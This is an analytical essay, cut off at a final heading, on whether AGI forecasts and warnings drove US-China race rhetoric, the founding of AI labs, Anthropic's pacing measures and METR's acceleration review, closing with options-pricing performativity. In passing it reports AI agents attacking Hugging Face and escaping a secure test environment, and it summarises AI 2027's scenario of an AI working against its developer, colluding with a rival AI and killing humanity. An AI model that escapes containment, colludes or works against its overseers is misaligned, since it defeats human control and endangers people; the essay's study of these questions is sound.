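Americans feared losing an AI race to China about seven years before *Situational Awareness* was published. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan set industrial targets, including an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, and did not describe a contest for superintelligence. American defence contractors and think tanks nevertheless compared it to the space race. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) examined whether talk of a race might encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely.

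In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, 20 months before *Situational Awareness* came out. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces much of the work on these controls to a few people, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and worked at Schmidt's commission.

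After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, senior Biden officials became more concerned about AGI. Some people in Washington policy circles came to believe that it might arrive soon and suddenly, and give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. Writers on AI risk had discussed these possibilities for years. Their work may have influenced the government mainly through people who had spent part of their careers on AI risk, which is harder to trace than the effect of one famous essay. The chip controls also had ordinary military reasons, so it is difficult to say how much the ideas about AGI contributed to them.

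Companies also promoted the idea of an AI race with China, often when it suited their business. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that this tactic is an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

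### A different race in the Action Plan

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its statement that it is "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win. Any link between this language and *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027* is only an assumption, but the record of lobbying is much clearer. When the administration asked for comments on the plan, OpenAI sent a document that mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for AI training.

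The race in the Action Plan also has a different goal. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to reach superintelligence first. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." His colleague Sriram Krishnan called predictions of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong". These statements indicate that the administration did not take its views from Aschenbrenner.

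The administration's decisions about chips are stronger evidence. It has repeatedly loosened export controls and has allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Selling advanced chips to a rival makes little sense if a lead of a few months might decide the fate of the world. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. In early 2025 the administration also set out to dismiss all probationary government employees. According to Rendall and colleagues, this meant losing most of the federal staff who worked on AI.

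In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks the forecasts that Aschenbrenner's essay put dates on and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected a security response, but looser export controls and commercial deals followed instead. For example, he wanted the largest data centres built in the United States, but American companies have planned some of them in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

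All this is strong evidence against the idea that the administration was carrying out Aschenbrenner's plan, but weaker evidence against the possibility that officials used the race narrative to justify what they already wanted. On his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, as he had promised during the campaign. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. Sacks then cited R1 as evidence that Trump had been right to revoke the order, but Trump had made the promise months before the release, so R1 cannot have been the reason for it.

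American officials still talk about winning. In spring 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. Around then, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the United States and China were considering official talks on AI, and that Bessent was leading the American side. In September, amid growing calls for a slowdown, Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and claimed that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else. Aschenbrenner would agree that the United States must win, but he wanted the lead partly so that the country would have room to slow down.

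### *AI 2027* in Washington

In *AI 2027*, the race between the United States and China is part of the danger. An American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. China's leaders start taking AGI seriously in mid-2026 and combine the country's AI efforts around a company called DeepCent, and Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models. OpenBrain then finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against it. With DeepCent close behind, a small committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

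In the "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. The American and Chinese systems eventually make a secret deal with each other, and AI wipes out humanity with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down, and OpenBrain builds a safer replacement with added computing power from other American companies. The United States stays ahead and negotiates a settlement with China. Some readers will conclude that racing is suicidal, while others will notice that America could risk slowing down only because it was ahead, which is close to Aschenbrenner's argument for racing.

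The scenario may also have influenced Vice President Vance, who told Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read it. In the interview, he wondered whether China would pause if the United States did, and worried that Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. The committee in the scenario faces much the same dilemma. But Vance could have heard this worry almost anywhere in Washington, and his speech in Paris that February had already put American leadership ahead of caution.

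Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, suggests that *AI 2027* reflected what the defence world already thought. Lindsay, who studies technology and international security at Georgia Tech, quotes a passage in which American officials believe they must keep building more capable AI or "catastrophically lose to China", and says the scenario compactly captures fears that are more widely shared among defence intellectuals. He is a hostile reader who puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at about zero, but his point about the defence world does not depend on that forecast. If he is right, officials who found the scenario convincing may have done so because they already agreed with it.

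On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo, the scenario's first author, testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. His five-minute statement, reproduced in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), describes a race between AI companies and never mentions China. "Anthropic and OpenAI are racing each other towards superintelligence," he said, by trying to automate AI research. He gave them about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. He asked Congress to make the industry more transparent and to move computing power away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, he said, the two companies use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and cutting this to 10 per cent would slow them significantly.

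Leaving China out changes which policies make sense. Congress can't slow down a Chinese company, so a senator who fears Chinese companies has a reason to let American ones hurry. But Congress can regulate Anthropic and OpenAI together, so neither would fall behind the other.

*AI 2027* made Kokotajlo well known and probably helped him get the invitation, though this is also an inference. Recent events explain the hearing at least as well. In July, about a thousand AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gave senators good reason to want an explanation even if they had never read *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo spent much of his statement on what the attack showed about the industry.

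### Did warnings make the Pentagon want AI more?

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus says he believes that people who warned that AGI was near have accelerated what they hoped to slow down. He was responding to a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted letting the military use the company's AI for mass surveillance or for drones that operate without human control. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes.

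Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive perhaps "in part because of the hype". AI companies naturally say their products will change the world. Officials are more likely to believe this when they also hear it from people who seem independent of the companies, and who even fear the products. An official may then remember that the technology is powerful but forget that it is dangerous. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says claims from these seemingly independent people "whet Hegseth's appetite".

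This could easily happen, and *Situational Awareness* came close to encouraging it. But Marcus offers no evidence that Hegseth read or heard any of these warnings. Military interest in AI is also older than the texts. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, was asking technology companies to help the Pentagon keep up with China, and the Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024.

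Marcus's charge is less convincing if the models were useful, because their usefulness could explain the Pentagon's eagerness. Marcus thought they were much less useful than advertised, but according to Kokotajlo's testimony, AI was writing almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic by September 2026. A defence secretary could want software that can break into another organisation's computers without having read an essay.

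### Chinese readers

Chinese articles and videos about *AI 2027* began to appear within a day of its release, and many left out the rivalry with the United States. The most prominent article appeared on the financial site Sina Finance and the news site The Paper. Its timeline runs from late 2025 to December 2027 and never mentions China. One user of the video site Bilibili posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors. The excerpt ended before they discussed the race with China. Another writer kept almost the whole plot, including the stolen model and Taiwan, but presented it as science fiction, in a post that had 24 views two weeks later.

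The writers probably made most of these cuts themselves to avoid trouble, although editors or officials may have asked for some. The original English website remained accessible in China, so the censors do not seem to have been very worried about it. Someone who read only the Sina Finance version would have learned that superintelligence might come soon, but not that Americans expected China to race for it.

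People who had read the original *AI 2027* were often annoyed. A discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu had more than 155,000 views, and many commenters complained that the scenario was biased against China. Some suspected that it was meant to influence US policy. People who think a story is nonsense may still treat it as a guide to the other side's intentions, as in the earlier example of Washington and Beijing. But the commenters were members of the public, and no public evidence shows whether China's leaders have read *AI 2027*.

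Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the Action Plan came out. At one meeting, a Chinese participant pointed to its opening claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI" and said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, reported second-hand, but a race could plausibly start this way, with people in either country who want to go slowly losing arguments when the other country announces that it is going fast.

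China's public response was conciliatory. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced an AI governance plan that called for "global solidarity". The Chinese government also has far more reason to pay attention to an official American plan than to a scenario by a small non-profit.

### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, one of the two people who examined race rhetoric in 2018, has since become the main critic of the race narrative. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), he calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and on this view the real competitors are American companies, which cite the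 Chinese threat to get what they want from their own government. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with three colleagues, follows this lobbying from export controls to military partnerships and lighter regulation.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction of a US-China AI race dangerous because it could come true. If American officials believe it, they may refuse to cooperate on safety and treat regulation as a luxury. Chinese officials may then decide that they have to race too. Rendall and colleagues agree that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, though it does not appear to be racing now.

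China's official documents mostly support him. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted move to bring computing power under central control, which Transformer calls necessary for a serious American-style state project. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. Spending also differs greatly. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

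Some specialists think this picture is too reassuring. Researchers at CSET, a security and technology think tank at Georgetown University, agree that China is ahead in putting AI to use but insist that it also has a state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. It is investing in large language models, brain-inspired systems and "embodied" AI, which learns from acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most likely way to reach an early form of AGI. If they are right, the absence of an enormous state data centre proves little, because China's AGI programme would not need to look like America's. (CSET and Transformer have both received money from the same foundation, so here at least the funding does not predict the conclusion.)

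The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. China's newest Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The state-owned Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI, and Reuters reports that the authorities have told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Official documents could also conceal a secret programme.

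The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because wanting AGI doesn't require believing that whoever gets it first will dominate the world. There is good evidence that Chinese companies and parts of the Chinese state want AGI, but very little that China's leaders see it as a race that someone will win once and for all. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts the American obsession with AGI to several Chinese races, which include efficiency, adoption and physical machines, according to one Brookings specialist. These could make China a formidable competitor even if it never tries to reach superintelligence first.

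The two countries would be rivals even without the race narrative. They disagree about Taiwan and compete in trade and military technology, and AI matters to all three. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that some competition in AI is inevitable, but they dispute that it has to be a winner-takes-all race.

Critics of the narrative now commonly argue that it could fulfil itself. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) found the charge of "self-reinforced militarisation" in its literature review, and a similar warning appears in the essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). One contributor, the historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman, describes how domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as much as real need does. But these are mostly arguments about what could happen, and so far nobody has shown that American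 talk of a race changed a Chinese decision.

Even if China did start to race, it would be hard to show that AI scenarios were the cause. The clearest signs of a race would be an order to pool the country's computing power, a merger of its leading developers, or a national target for AGI. But Chinese leaders have faced American chip controls since 2022, and they can see American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and AI improving quickly. Any of these could persuade them to race even if no official had read *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027*.

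## What AI laboratories did with safety warnings and plans

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky has warned for about two decades that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If he is right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped create two of the companies now competing to build AGI.

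Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, since he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Records from the time are better evidence than his tweet.

### How the warnings reached the founders

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. That summer Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and used the trip to approach Peter Thiel, an investor and donor to the institute. Thiel's firm became one of DeepMind's first large backers. So Altman was right about the funding, but the founders already wanted to build AGI. Legg had finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008. He kept building AI even though he took the warnings seriously and, in a 2011 interview, called it his "number 1 risk for this century".

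The evidence is stronger for OpenAI. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argues that a machine far cleverer than people would be very hard to stop if it had the wrong goals. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August. In February 2015 Sam Altman praised it in a blog post and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he told Musk in an email that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They and several others announced OpenAI that December. The email became public through a later lawsuit between Musk and Altman.

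Musk and Altman named Bostrom's book, gave their reasons in private and acted within about a year. This is better evidence of influence than there is for any government, but it doesn't show what they would have done without the book. Both were already interested in AI, and Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 gave them a rival to worry about. Without the book, they might have started an ordinary company, or started later.

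Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Transformer describes them as alarmed by OpenAI's pace. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, gives his reasons for founding it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He had worked on AI risks since 2016 and wondered whether to work in the field at all. He decided that the size of the risk depended on how people built the technology, so a careful company could make the whole industry safer by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For instance, he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

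Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks the safety gains do not justify the race to superintelligence, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

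Altman in 2015 and Amodei in 2021 both reasoned that somebody would build advanced AI and that it had better be somebody careful. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), defending Anthropic, gave illustrative numbers, in which a company puts the chance of things going well at 80 per cent if it builds advanced AI quickly and 60 per cent if a rival does. Stopping alone then looks like a mistake, because the rival would build it instead.

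The same example shows how a warning can encourage people to build AI. The risks in it are 20 and 40 per cent, a difference of 20 percentage points. If the founders had thought AI only a quarter as dangerous, the risks would have been 5 and 10 per cent, a difference of only 5 points. A warning that makes AI seem four times as dangerous, whoever builds it, also makes it seem four times as important to be the one who builds it. It has this effect only on readers who think that they would be safer than the alternative and that nobody can stop the project. Several companies now believe that they would be the safer builder, and they can't all be right. Each new entrant may also raise the danger for everyone, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

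### Would someone have built it anyway?

The main reply to Altman's claim is that companies had enough reason to pursue the technology without any warnings. Google had started a deep learning group by 2011. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and technology companies began competing for the few people who could build such systems. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. These companies wanted better search, translation and advertising, and would have wanted them even if Bostrom had not written about AI.

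This makes it likely that powerful AI would have arrived in any case, but it is weaker evidence about when. OpenAI bet earlier and more heavily than Google on very large language models. Google had a comparable chatbot in 2022 but had not released it to the public, and its managers reportedly declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If OpenAI would not have existed without the warnings, they probably made the commercial race start earlier. Nobody knows how much earlier, since a company with other founders might have made the same bet a year later. The warnings also affected what sort of companies took part. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all talked about catastrophe from early on, while Facebook's did not.

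"Someone will build it anyway" may be a correct reading of history, but it was also one of the founders' reasons for building, and such a belief can come true because enough capable people hold it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett 2026) argues that the companies now spread this belief. It compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's is confident and about a thousand words long, while Amodei's is full of qualifications and about ten thousand, but Barkett finds the same moves in both. Each author says he is not a prophet and then prophesies, presents AGI as the next stage of history, admits some risks within an optimistic story, and implies that his kind of company is indispensable without describing it as a business. Both essays leave out futures in which development is slower or other institutions are in charge,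 so neither argues against them.

Barkett accepts that chief executives write like this to please investors and regulators, but he thinks this explanation is incomplete because the essays also help to establish the executives as the people entitled to decide about the technology. His evidence is a close reading of two texts, and he says this method cannot show whether readers were persuaded. The comparison is good evidence of how the companies present AGI, but it doesn't show that this presentation helped the companies recruit engineers or stop laws.

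Amodei's 2026 essays fit the description less well. He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and he asks the government to limit his own industry's speed. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) answers that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable for companies to build. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

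### A slogan, an essay and a lawsuit

The idea of slowing down reached Amodei's essays through a series of texts that can be traced. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement that Kokotajlo found encouraging. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. The statement also influenced the planners at the AI Futures Project, which had just published *AI 2040*. Within about a week, members of the project responded with *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a list of ways to slow down inside the United States. *How to pace the US frontier* noted that *AI 2040* put international agreement before serious domestic regulation, and that the reverse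 order might be better in reality.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which takes its title phrase from the employees' statement and links to it. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

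Amodei's borrowing of the phrase is documented, but he gives other reasons for changing his mind. He says AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build AI, and he cites the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He writes that the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. By his own account, a few months of events did more to change his policy than three years of other people's warnings. He took wording and some of his options from the earlier texts once he wanted them.

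Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly welcomed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. As Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs argue that Amodei's essay and the replies amounted to an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. They also cite a July statement by senior employees as a sign that the coordination began earlier. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation.

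Public texts are useful in an assurance game because a public exchange of promises is the easiest way for rivals to come to expect restraint from each other. The suit concerns such exchanges, which raise suspicion under competition law because companies can use them to fix prices without ever meeting. So far the plaintiffs have only made allegations, and a court may decide that four executives did not agree to anything by praising a policy proposal. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and wrote that the government should mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. Until a court or the government settles the question, company lawyers have a reason to discourage executives from answering one another in public, which makes a joint slowdown harder to arrange.

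### A forecast that triggers a company's own rule

Under Anthropic's safety policy, a forecast can have consequences even if it persuades nobody outside the company. The policy contains a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress, which applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed in current ones.

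Such a rule makes sense because preparing safeguards and measuring acceleration both take time. Staff of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks before publishing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A company that waited for that kind of evidence could be months into a dangerous period before its rule applied.

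The rule resembles the earlier invented example in which governments impose a moratorium whenever a respected forecast falls below 48 months. But here Anthropic both makes the forecast and is bound by the result, so it has a motive to forecast a number just short of the threshold. Nobody has shown that it did this, but the events of the autumn show why outsiders might worry. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

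*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that, from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed it already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic's announcement came five days after METR published, which suggests that the review influenced it, though Anthropic may have been about to reach the same conclusion. By declaring the threshold met based on what it expected, the company could also accept METR's practical point without saying that its August report had been wrong.

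Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the confidential information it was removing "could accelerate other AI developers". The fear was that a document about how quickly AI is improving might be self-fulfilling and make it improve more quickly. METR kept the right to say that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

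Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a leading company speeds up its research would help rivals copy it. But the redactions also protect trade secrets just before a share offering, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted. METR's conclusion remains public, and a rival that reads "about twice as fast" may decide to cut safety to keep up, even without the missing data. The public has to take the conclusion largely on trust, and Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

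### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November, in *Part 2* of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) more securely and align the model better, and that no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI, by contrast, had paused training for a second time in September after its agents again escaped a secure test environment, according to Fortune. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 Anthropic employees were also moving to safety work.

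Anthropic delayed the model alone, which was a larger concession than investors had reason to expect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz interpreted the prospectus from a month earlier, in October, to mean that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did, and that its business plan depended on using AI to improve AI.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the project's forecasters think is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. Both assessments can be right, because six weeks may be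 a large share of a company's lead over its rivals and still make little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive.

A mandatory waiting period matters more in the model. Amodei proposed that the law should make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the longer wait, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because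 researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI takeoff, so their result checks the arithmetic but gives little independent support to the assumptions.

Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. None of these measures would add nearly that much time. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Lifland commends Amodei for publishing his thoughts but believes that years of delay are necessary. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed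 by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

The delay could matter more as a signal. A company that gives up six weeks in a close race offers its rivals some evidence that it would keep to a joint agreement, and in an assurance game that evidence makes restraint more attractive to them. The rivals have to believe the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that a false public claim would probably bring out a whistleblower. Evaluators working inside the company could settle such doubts, and Amodei describes them as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

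In August, the AI Futures Project had also written about waiting periods as a way to limit the models used for AI research, and elsewhere it had called them "deployment lags". Amodei's proposal is specific enough that the resemblance is some evidence he took it from the group, but Anthropic's staff may have thought of it independently, since holding a new model back for testing is a familiar practice. He did not adopt the measure the group prefers, a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, so if plans are influencing the laboratories here, the laboratories are choosing the least demanding parts.

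### Did the forecasts speed things up?

If forecasts of rapid progress attract money and talent, progress should tend to be faster than forecast, as in the invented example where publishing an honest estimate of 60 months brought AI in 42. *AI 2027* allows a rough test of this. According to Mowshowitz, progress was several months ahead of its timeline by November 2026. The acceleration at Anthropic also surprised some of the people best placed to predict it. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. These are only a few people's expectations, and Greenblatt and METR may have been estimating slightly different things.

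Positive feedback would produce errors in this direction, but so would forecasters being too cautious, even if nobody acted on what they published. Forecasters often start from the past rate of change, which works well for most questions but badly when change speeds up. Some of the surprise also came from the technology itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

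METR's findings suggest a third explanation, that AI has been speeding up AI research. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. One of its calculations suggests that the company is now improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, an increase of 0.9 times that rate. If both figures are right, everything else, including any money or staff that forecasts attracted, accounts for only about 0.2 times the earlier rate. METR was very unsure of the 80 per cent, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data put the current rate between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one. These figures also leave out any effect forecasts had before October 2025, when investors were already paying for the computers that this research now uses.

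Companies automated their research on purpose, and both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* had described how doing so could put one of them far ahead. The papers may therefore have encouraged what they predicted. But the statistician I. J. Good had written about machines designing better machines in 1965, and any company that sells a programming assistant will try it on its own programs. Critics had also called *AI 2027*'s timeline a fantasy a year earlier, so it was not a consensus that everyone was working to fulfil.

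Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already been saying much the same thing that METR found. The companies have more power than anyone else to make a forecast about AI come true. They also see unreleased models and internal plans months before other forecasters do, which would make their predictions more accurate even if those predictions influenced nobody.

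## What markets show about investors as readers

Investors leave a better record of their reactions than ministers or engineers do. Every trade has a price and a time, so if a text changes investors' minds, prices should move soon after they read it. Many other things also move prices, which makes the effect of a text hard to isolate. The best-documented case of a text changing a market is a formula for pricing options, which took several years to have that effect.

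### A formula that traders carried onto the floor

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a set date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what this right should cost:

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

Here S is today's share price, K the fixed price, T the time left in years and r the interest rate. N(d) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve falls below d. The volatility σ measures how much the share price moves in a typical year, and it is the only input that traders have to estimate. For a one-year option to buy a $100 share at $100, with an interest rate of 5 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, the formula gives $10.45.

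A trader can use the same mathematics to profit when the market price differs from the formula's. If the option sells for $14, the trader can sell it, buy about 0.64 of a share to offset the risk, and adjust that holding as the share price moves. If the formula's assumptions hold, the trader keeps roughly $3.55, the difference between the two prices. Each trader who does this pushes the option's price down towards $10.45, so even when the formula described prices badly, its readers had a reason to make trades that moved prices closer to it.

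The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, working partly with Yuval Millo, traced how this happened at the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in April 1973. Black sold sheets of calculated prices, and traders took them onto the floor. In the first months, market prices often differed from the formula by 30 to 40 per cent. The economist Mark Rubinstein tested prices from the later 1970s and found typical gaps of about 2 per cent. Trading also became cheaper over those years, which made the formula's assumptions more realistic. MacKenzie thinks the formula helped lower these costs too, because it made options look less like gambling and so helped the exchange to grow.

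Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, gives a reason to give the formula less credit. He compared modern option prices with nineteenth-century ones and found that the level of prices had moved much closer to the model. But the main change, a sharp fall in option prices relative to how much shares actually moved, appeared as soon as the Chicago exchange opened. Few traders can have been using the formula by then, so some of the improvement probably came from having a large central market.

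The close fit ended with the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by almost 23 per cent in a day. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* uses the crash as its main example of how people can undermine a model by using it. Many large investors had bought portfolio insurance, which relied on the formula to limit their losses. The insurance required them to sell more and more share-index futures as prices fell, according to an article reposted by Today in the Markets. This was sensible if few investors did it, but so many did that their selling probably deepened the fall. When Rubinstein repeated his tests after the crash, he found that option prices no longer followed the formula. Protection against large falls now cost more than the formula predicted, a pattern that traders call the volatility skew. Mixon found the skew in nineteenth-century prices too,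 so the crash may have brought back an older pattern.

### A forecast that became a schedule

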